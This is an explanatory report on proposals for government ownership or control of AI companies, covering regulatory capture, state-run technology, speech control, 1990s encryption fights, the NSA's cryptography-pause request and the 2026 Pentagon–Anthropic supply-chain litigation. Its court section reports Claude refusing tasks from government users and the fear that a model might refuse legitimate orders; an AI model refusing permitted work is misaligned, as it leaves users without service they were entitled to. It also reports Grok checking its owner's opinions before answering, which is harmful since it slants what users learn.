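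Adam Thierer's case against nationalisation, which R Street published in June 2026, relies heavily on this kind of reasoning. Thierer sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago. He argues that officials who owned part of the industry would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing politicians, and those that succeeded would use the government's protection to keep out newcomers. Thierer also expects America to lose ground abroad, because its lead came from private investment and competition.

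The article's best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the routes and fares of American airlines. In four decades the board did not admit a single new major airline. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much less. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn described how a regulator can come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. This doesn't require bribery, because a commission responsible for an industry's service depends on the existing companies to provide it and gradually comes to see their interests as the public's. President Carter appointed Kahn to run the board in 1977. Kahn concluded that capture had gone too far for reform and helped to abolish the board.

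This is strong evidence against letting officials decide who may enter the AI industry and what they may charge. It is much less relevant to safety rules, because Congress left aircraft safety to a separate agency, which kept regulating after the board closed.

Government ownership creates similar pressures. R Street quotes reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned firms suffer from "politically motivated ownership interference" and can become channels for patronage. The Trump administration has used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The OECD's findings describe common faults but do not establish that state-owned firms always perform worse. The OECD also publishes guidelines for running such firms well, which suggests it thinks they can succeed.

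Officials can also be biased towards delay, because a regulator who approves a dangerous model will be blamed, while one who holds up a harmless model for a month probably won't be. In June 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting reduces the income that pays for the model (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government approves. Delay is therefore expensive, but it may still be justified in some cases.

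### The record of state-run technology

Frey thinks centralised bureaucracies can do well at catching up, when they know what to copy and mainly need to organise its production, but do badly at the frontier, where nobody knows what will work. Under Khrushchev, the Soviet Union built Zelenograd as its answer to Silicon Valley. It had plenty of scientific talent, but officials in Moscow directed the research, while engineers in California moved between start-ups that were trying many things at once. French planners could likewise set useful targets while technology advanced predictably, but computers changed too quickly for their forecasts.

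However, some of this evidence also counts against private concentration. Japan's car workers were 17 percent more productive than America's by 1980, partly because its companies coordinated closely with their suppliers, but the same arrangements later crowded out new software companies. In the United States, by contrast, government antitrust officials helped open the market by pressing IBM to sell its software separately from its machines and by breaking up the telephone company AT&T. Frey's history therefore supports competition more than it supports leaving companies alone.

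Frey's evidence about AI is now outdated. He cited language models' score of about 5 percent on ARC, a reasoning test, as a sign that making models bigger would not be enough. Later models have scored far higher, even on a harder version of the test. But companies achieved this partly by training models to reason at length before answering, not just by making them bigger. Competitors quickly adopted the idea, which is roughly how Frey says frontier technology advances.

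The Atomic Energy Commission is an American example of the state controlling a whole technology. From 1946 it owned the plants and laboratories that had made the atomic bomb. According to The Hill, it put weapons ahead of civilian power, exploded bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about the tests. The article's suggestion that a different policy might have brought electricity costs close to zero is speculation. The commission also both promoted nuclear technology and judged whether it was safe, until Congress gave the safety role to a new agency in the 1970s. Kalash fears the same conflict of interest when a government both owns and regulates AI companies.

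Thierer's article does not deal with the obvious counter-examples, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Both were government programmes at the technological frontier that succeeded within a few years. The Manhattan Project even avoided relying on one attempt, because its managers did not know which method would produce enough material for a bomb and paid for several at once. But both projects had one customer and a goal that everyone could recognise when they reached it. A race to build a particular AI weapon might be similar, but an industry that serves hospitals, schools and millions of small businesses has no single customer or goal.

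A national AI project could be large. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP and Apollo 0.8 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*. Spending at Apollo's peak share would come to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of it could pay for a training run some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, about two years sooner than expected. This advantage looks smaller now that investors plan to put some $700 billion into the industry in a single year, although they divide it among many companies and uses.

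Publicly funded research has a better record than state control. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point to America's long history of fostering technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications. The Hill complains that the Defense Department delayed the internet by up to 17 years by restricting access to its predecessor, ARPANET. But the department had also paid for ARPANET and for work on the common language that later joined separate networks. Most objectors can accept this kind of support, because a government that funds dozens of universities and lets each choose its own methods increases the number of attempts.

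The economist Tyler Cowen bases his objection more on what governments can organise today than on history. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of his March column, he accepts that top-down control produced the atomic bomb but points out that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. He adds that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have usually failed to scale up advanced software. Cowen concludes that nationalisation would ruin the companies responsible for America's lead and hand that lead to its competitors. He would have the armed forces buy AI from private suppliers instead.

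The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* gives examples of weak government software. The health-insurance website Healthcare.gov failed at launch after years of preparation, and the tax authority needed billions of dollars to update its systems. Lockwood, in *The national security case for public AI*, adds that a government cannot fix a shortage of skilled people with money alone.

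Cowen's point about pay is strongest against hard nationalisation. In Aschenbrenner's version of a national project, private contractors could keep employing and paying the researchers. But private contractors also built much of Healthcare.gov, and officials managed them badly until engineers from technology companies came to help. So even a project run by contractors would need officials who could tell good work from bad.

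### Could AI do the planner's job?

In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to manage the Soviet economy. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the authorities refused to pay for it because it would have cost more than a trillion of today's dollars. Advanced AI has revived the idea that computers could solve the problems of central planning.

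Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It can turn people's local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and it can process far more data than any human manager. Even in the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain had software that told each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

They support the argument with a model of a company, which compares a headquarters that owns all the shops with local managers who own one each. In a simplified version all *N* shops are alike, and headquarters can keep track of *K* of them. Central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, a manager could achieve only a share α of the uncoordinated value. If local knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership produces more whenever

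λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten shops and α at 0.2, coordination must make effort more than six times as valuable to satisfy the formula if headquarters can follow only two shops. If AI lets headquarters follow all ten, coordination need only make effort 25 percent more valuable. But local ownership does better in the model when local knowledge cannot be transferred.

The model is about companies, which differ greatly from a planned economy. Mrs. Fields bought its flour at market prices, and customers who disliked its cookies could go elsewhere. The economist Sinclair Davidson argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024) that planning within a company works only because outside markets supply prices. Goldfarb also doubts, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that the results extend to whole economies. He thinks AI might equally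 well give a restaurant owner the forecasting skills that only a large chain has today.

The Cosmos Institute also argues that competition creates new knowledge. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company launched the Walkman anyway and people bought it. A planner who trusted the surveys would have cancelled it. An AI planner might avoid this mistake by testing thousands of products on a small scale, but it would then be recreating much of a market under a single owner. In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, a reader doubts that AI will stay bad at social reasoning for long, and notes that an economy could become much more centralised without being fully planned.

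AI may well let governments and large companies manage more from the centre. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect local decisions to keep an advantage in periods of innovation and uncertainty, and frontier AI research is both innovative and uncertain. A government also has to decide how to organise AI development before it has the AI that might help it decide. Objectors also cannot assume that private markets will keep knowledge dispersed. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu observes that the corporations leading AI development are themselves in the business of centralising information.

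### Incompetent and dangerous at the same time

Objectors can seem to contradict themselves when they argue that a government cannot launch a website but that people should fear its AI. Thierer, for example, predicts that AI would stagnate under government ownership, but also that officials would use it to control speech.

Both charges can be true because building AI and using it against people are different tasks. A system that wrongly identified one person in ten as a criminal would be useless to most businesses, but the police could still arrest everyone it flagged. Australia's welfare debt system made bad decisions that poor people could hardly challenge. Instead of building AI itself, a government could take over excellent models from private companies and then manage them badly. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay similarly argues that perfect central planning may be impossible,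 but a state with much better sensors and language models could attempt far more of it than today, and do serious damage.

The government's power would also depend on how good everyone else's AI was. A state project might advance at half the speed of a competitive industry, but if the law banned its competitors, it would still have the best AI in the country. That could be enough for a coup that relies on exclusive access. A slow state project would not protect the country from a foreign government with better AI, so Cowen's view of the arms race and civil libertarians' view of the danger at home could both be right.

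The charges of incompetence and tyranny conflict when private developers remain free to compete, because a badly run state laboratory would fall behind them. It might waste a great deal of public money, but it would not give the government better AI than its citizens could buy. An objector who expects this outcome has a good economic complaint but a much weaker argument about tyranny.

Predictions of stagnation may also appeal to people who want AI to develop slowly because they fear a catastrophe. They might prefer a government project slowed by bureaucracy to several fast companies. But the project would also need to be careful, and the Atomic Energy Commission's bomb tests are a poor precedent for government caution.

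## Government ownership and the control of speech and knowledge

Even a slow and wasteful state AI project could do harm if most people went to it for answers. Someone who distrusts a search engine's top result can open the next one, but a chatbot usually gives a single answer. Omissions are hard to notice because the answer sounds just as confident when something important is missing. People also use AI to summarise the news, draft letters and filter their messages, so whoever controls the model can influence what they learn.

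Writing with a slanted model can also change people's opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. The experiment covered only one topic, and because it was a single short session, it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

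### How a stake, licence or contract could change an answer

Developers can shape a model's answers in at least four ways. They choose the text it learns from, write the guidelines for grading its answers during training, add standing instructions that users rarely see, and run filters that block certain questions or replies. Changing one sentence in the guidelines can alter millions of conversations.

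Suppose people ask a chatbot whether the government's new tariffs have raised prices. If the government holds shares in the chatbot's developer, its representative on the board might complain that the answer is unfair. The answer could then change without anyone being ordered to lie. The executives ask their policy team to look into the complaint, the team rewrites the guideline on trade, and the next version of the model describes the matter as disputed.

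Under a licensing system, officials might not even have to complain to influence a model's answers. If a month's delay in approving a model would cost the company $500 million, and a blunt answer about tariffs raised the chance of a delay by one percentage point, softening the answer would be worth an expected $5 million to the company. A contract works more openly, because the government can specify the answers it wants from the models it buys. But a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions might give the government's version to everyone.

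In an article for R Street, Adam Thierer argues against government shareholdings in AI companies because they would make decisions about a model's design and acceptable answers political. If Washington can use its special share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant open, it could use a similar share to demand different answers from a model. He also cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. This example is closer to AI than the steel one because it concerns speech, but the government doesn't own the broadcasters, which suggests that it can put pressure on speech through licensing alone.

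In testimony to Congress published by FIRE (2024), Greg Lukianoff warned about a few government-backed companies, an outcome he called more likely than a government monopoly. He feared that it would let officials "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself", a concern that applies to licences too. He also compared AI to the printing press and predicted that attempts to contain it would fail. The history of printing supports his fear better than his prediction. From 1557 the English Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control over most printing, and in return the guild hunted down illegal presses. Printing survived, but licensing lasted, with interruptions, until 1695.

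In June 2026, David Sacks responded to Sanders's plan for public ownership by warning conservatives about a "Central Government AI". He wrote that they should fear it even more than a central bank digital currency, which many of them oppose because the government could use it to watch or block people's payments. He said such an AI would have "totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior" (Fortune, 2026). According to NewsX, he also warned in the same post that AI would "curate reality". Sacks was making a prediction about a system that does not exist, but some governments already have rules about what models may say.

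### Rules on answers in China and the United States

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

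A 2024 technical standard set out how developers should test their models for this assessment. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and answer at least 95 percent of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions covered subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes. To pass, a model therefore had to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid the subject altogether.

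These rules are the objectors' best evidence that a government can control AI's answers on a large scale. However, private companies built many of the Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, so China's example counts at least as much against government licensing of what models say as against public ownership. It also supports the case for open-weight models. DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025, and about a month later the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to discuss topics censored in China.

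The American rules are much weaker. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. If a developer breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

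The order covers only the government's own purchases, and a government may reasonably want neutral tools for its staff. But the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, so it takes a political position while demanding neutrality. A later president could keep the same contract terms and name a different ideology. Sacks was Trump's AI adviser when Trump signed the order, so his warning about government influence over AI looks somewhat selective.

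### When persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticise a company's speech and try to change its mind, but they may not threaten it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, said that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

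Courts ask how an official worded a request, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether the request mentioned bad consequences. A senator who says on television that a chatbot is biased is probably only persuading. An official who complains about the chatbot's answers while deciding whether to approve the next model is much closer to coercion.

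This protection has practical limits. A company that wants to please the government won't sue, and its users may never learn that officials asked for a change. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the court dismissed a case by social media users who could not show that official pressure had caused platforms to remove their posts. AI users would have similar trouble proving why a model gave a particular answer. The NRA's victory was also incomplete, because an appeals court granted Vullo immunity in 2025.

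With contracts, the government can usually decide what it pays for, but it can't freely use the money to control what a company says elsewhere. (Anthropic has made First Amendment claims of its own against the government.)

Full ownership could weaken these protections further. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, so a state-owned AI developer might have to respect its users' free speech. But the government may also choose its own messages, and its lawyers could argue that a state-owned model's answers are government speech, a question courts have not settled. If courts accepted that argument, *Vullo* would offer little help, because officials would have no private speaker to coerce.

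### The encryption disputes of the 1990s

The objectors' main precedent for government control of technical knowledge is the dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had designed it. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and the police could obtain both halves with legal authorisation. The scheme was voluntary, but the administration hoped that government purchases would help establish it.

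To find the right key, the police needed a block of data that the chip sent with each call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this block. With about 65,000 guesses, a caller could produce a fake block that passed the check, then use the encryption without letting the police find the key. Few people bought the chip, and the government soon gave up on it.

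Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He challenged the export rules in court in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that computer code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on publication. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Bernstein's side largely got what it wanted, but without a final ruling that would bind later governments.

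The restrictions had also made ordinary people less safe. American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for export, and much software still supported it long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites, including the NSA's website, to use it.

### The NSA's request to pause research

In 2026 the government worried that AI companies would find ways to break encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The next day, HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition to become a federal standard. Publication worked well because HAWK was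 still a candidate.

OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses in encryption already in use. The NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. The NSA had reportedly spent months using AI to test encryption standards itself and kept the results secret. Britain's cyber agency also took the danger seriously, and its technical director said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

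In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the cryptographic weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They appeared to be continuing their tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

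The companies credited that argument to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer cooperation with security agencies, but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view that others could find them too.

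How much a pause would help depends on how soon others would reach the same point. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, so even a few months' delay could protect a lot of data. But if a rival was already close, a pause would mainly leave defenders knowing less about what to replace.

The NSA has a better case now than it did in the 1990s. With Clipper, it helped design encryption that the police could get around. This time, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), it publicly urged a faster move to stronger encryption, and did so sooner than even the companies had expected. However, the request was secret, unlike the published rule that Bernstein could challenge in court. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the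 administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but approves of it.

A company that expects its next model to go through such a review may find it hard to refuse a request, even without a threat. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic published an argument against slowing research. If the government had owned them, it could have ordered the pause and decided whether to tell the public.

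### Dangerous knowledge and private influence

Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a working attack on the encryption banks use would help thieves before the banks could replace it, so researchers usually warn those responsible before publishing. But secrecy makes findings harder to check. A group of more than 20 cryptographers urged AI companies to share what they had tried, how much effort they had spent and which systems had resisted attack, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Outsiders cannot use such details to assess the December weaknesses while the companies withhold their methods.

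Secrecy can also feed rumours. Before Anthropic published a separate, largely theoretical set of results on 30 November, many people feared that AI had broken the internet's encryption. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz blamed those who had kept the papers secret for weeks. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) writes that commentators should have waited for publication.

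There may be no repair that would make it safe to publish knowledge about weapons. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The episode suggests that such knowledge is hard to contain, but also that a government can try to do so in open court, where the publisher can argue back.

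Private companies also control the answers their AI gives. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that concentrated corporate power undermines free speech. It says that X and Meta use AI to identify political dissidents and ban their accounts. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Grok displayed its searches, so users could see this, and those who objected could switch to another chatbot.

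## How Washington has gained leverage over AI companies, 2025–2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on how the armed forces might use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon could have switched to another supplier, and Anthropic offered to help it do so. The Trump administration went much further, ordering every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products and telling military contractors to stop all business with the company. Objectors to state control predict that governments will use power over AI companies to coerce them, and this dispute is the most direct American test of that prediction so far.

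### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons find and kill targets without human involvement. The Pentagon did not regard these limits as a danger at the time, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

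In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make decisions about killing, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers, for example, and AI could turn millions of those records into profiles of individual people. A promise to stay within the law would not rule this out. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that the promise is worth little because, in the post's view, the department has often ignored the law.

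Although the negotiations were polite on paper, they went badly in person. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a December conversation between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Michael asked whether Anthropic would let Claude help shoot down missiles heading for the United States. According to people close to the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

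On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, the law that Ackerman favours for confiscating AI companies. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the government considers Anthropic both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

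Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon had typically applied such designations to companies with ties to adversaries, such as Huawei and Kaspersky, according to AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the government had never publicly used one against an American company.

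The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. By that estimate, the government was threatening a loss at least ten times the size of the $200 million agreement it was entitled to end.

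The paperwork followed the announcements. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the broader law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders, in a district court in California.

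| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protects sensitive military computer systems | Protects technology purchases across the federal government |
| Who might pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
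| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the early decisions, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

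In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was becoming more hostile in the press. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing the measures.

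Lin held that Section 3252 deals with hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the defence secretary to consider less drastic measures, and she found no sign that Hegseth had done so. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had done it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

The government also changed its account of the danger. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, the government argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

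Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. The Pentagon was already doing so, and by 11 September was close to moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

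### When training counts as manipulation

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two weeks later. Two of the panel's three judges had appeared sceptical of Anthropic's case at the hearing in May, when they questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

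The central question was what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that the word implied bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the law. The majority disagreed, holding that training a model to refuse certain requests could count as manipulating the product's design and operation because it affects how the product works. According to the National Law Review, the judges accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that Section 4713 did not require one.

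Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" (quoted in MeriTalk). The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail to act when needed. The majority also cited earlier cases in which Claude refused tasks from government users, although Anthropic later fixed those problems (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national-security work.

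Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from the wording of the laws. A company that openly trains its model to refuse some tasks is hardly an "adversary" trying to "subvert" a system, but it might be a "person" who can "manipulate" one. The technical findings are also compatible, because Anthropic cannot alter a model it has already delivered but can train the next one differently.

The courts did disagree on free speech. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views, since officials had kept working with the company through years of its public advocacy. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion. She reasoned that if Michael truly believed Anthropic might sabotage the armed forces, he would not have tried to sign a contract with it the day after the designation. Both arguments are plausible, but hers fits the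 order of events better, because the threats began only after the dispute had become public.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She applied the traditional rule that a general phrase at the end of a list in a law takes its meaning from the specific items before it. She therefore read "otherwise manipulate" to cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage listed earlier. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate a contractor for openly enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked.

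The National Law Review suggests that the majority's reading of "supply-chain risk" might cover, for example, a software company that can send out updates or one that can cut off customers who don't pay. The consequences for AI are broader, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with building biological weapons. If such training is enough to make a developer a supply-chain risk, officials could choose which developers to designate. They would still have to justify the decision on national-security grounds, but the majority showed them considerable deference on that question.

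On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider orders.

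Several of the groups that object to state control supported Anthropic in the case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed a joint brief with FIRE and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Former military leaders also supported the company, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

### Why the Pentagon wanted no conditions

The government has a serious argument about reliability. A commander who relies on AI to defend a base needs to know it will work during an attack. If a supplier has trained the model to avoid some uses of force, the model might misjudge the situation and refuse a legitimate order. Testing reduces this risk but cannot cover every situation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company keeps control over lawful military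 uses of an essential system. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business.

A second argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Hegseth therefore presented the dispute as a choice between an elected commander-in-chief and "unelected tech executives".

Dean Ball, who was a White House adviser when the Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement, accepts part of this case in *Clawed*, an essay he published in Hyperdimensional soon after the designation. He distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer may say that its fighter jet is not certified to fly above a certain altitude and that flying higher would void the warranty, but it would be strange for the manufacturer to forbid the air force to fly higher. Ball thinks Anthropic's terms were more like policy limits than technical ones, and that the armed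 forces probably should not accept such terms.

But he denies that the terms were outrageous. Military contracts often restrict how the armed forces may use a product. Starlink, for example, limits the countries in which customers may use its satellite service. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had agreed to Anthropic's prohibitions. Technical and policy limits are also hard to separate in practice. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that Claude was not yet good enough, which resembles a technical limit, like a jet's lack of certification.

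Ball also takes the subcontractor problem seriously. The Pentagon might buy a targeting system from another company and later discover that it runs on Claude, with Anthropic's conditions attached. Cancelling Anthropic's own contract with the Pentagon would not solve this.

He suggests less restrictive ways to deal with it. The Pentagon could have ended the contract, said publicly that it would not accept policy limits, and advised its contractors not to accept them from subcontractors. For classified work, it could have written a new procurement rule that banned such limits and gave subcontractors a fixed time to waive them. A company that refused would have lost only its classified military business.

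The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon was entitled to stop using Claude altogether instead of reviewing its uses one system at a time. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of hidden subcontractors, but it does not justify Hegseth's broader order, because the armed forces gain no reliability by barring a company that makes their lorry tyres from using Claude for its payroll.

### Democratic control and government control

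*Clawed* is also about who should control frontier AI. Hegseth had claimed to speak for the American people as well as their president, and Ball warns against equating government control with democratic control. Democratic control means that the public decides, through laws its representatives have debated and can change, rather than whoever holds office. The two can coincide, but Ball thinks the gap between them has always existed and is growing.

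Hegseth settled whether the armed forces should use AI for mass surveillance, as far as Pentagon contracts were concerned, without a vote in Congress. His January 2026 memorandum required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". Both sides in the dispute used a contract to pursue the policy they wanted. Ball says that people who want a change of policy used to seek a law, but now expect Congress to do nothing and use whatever other tool is available.

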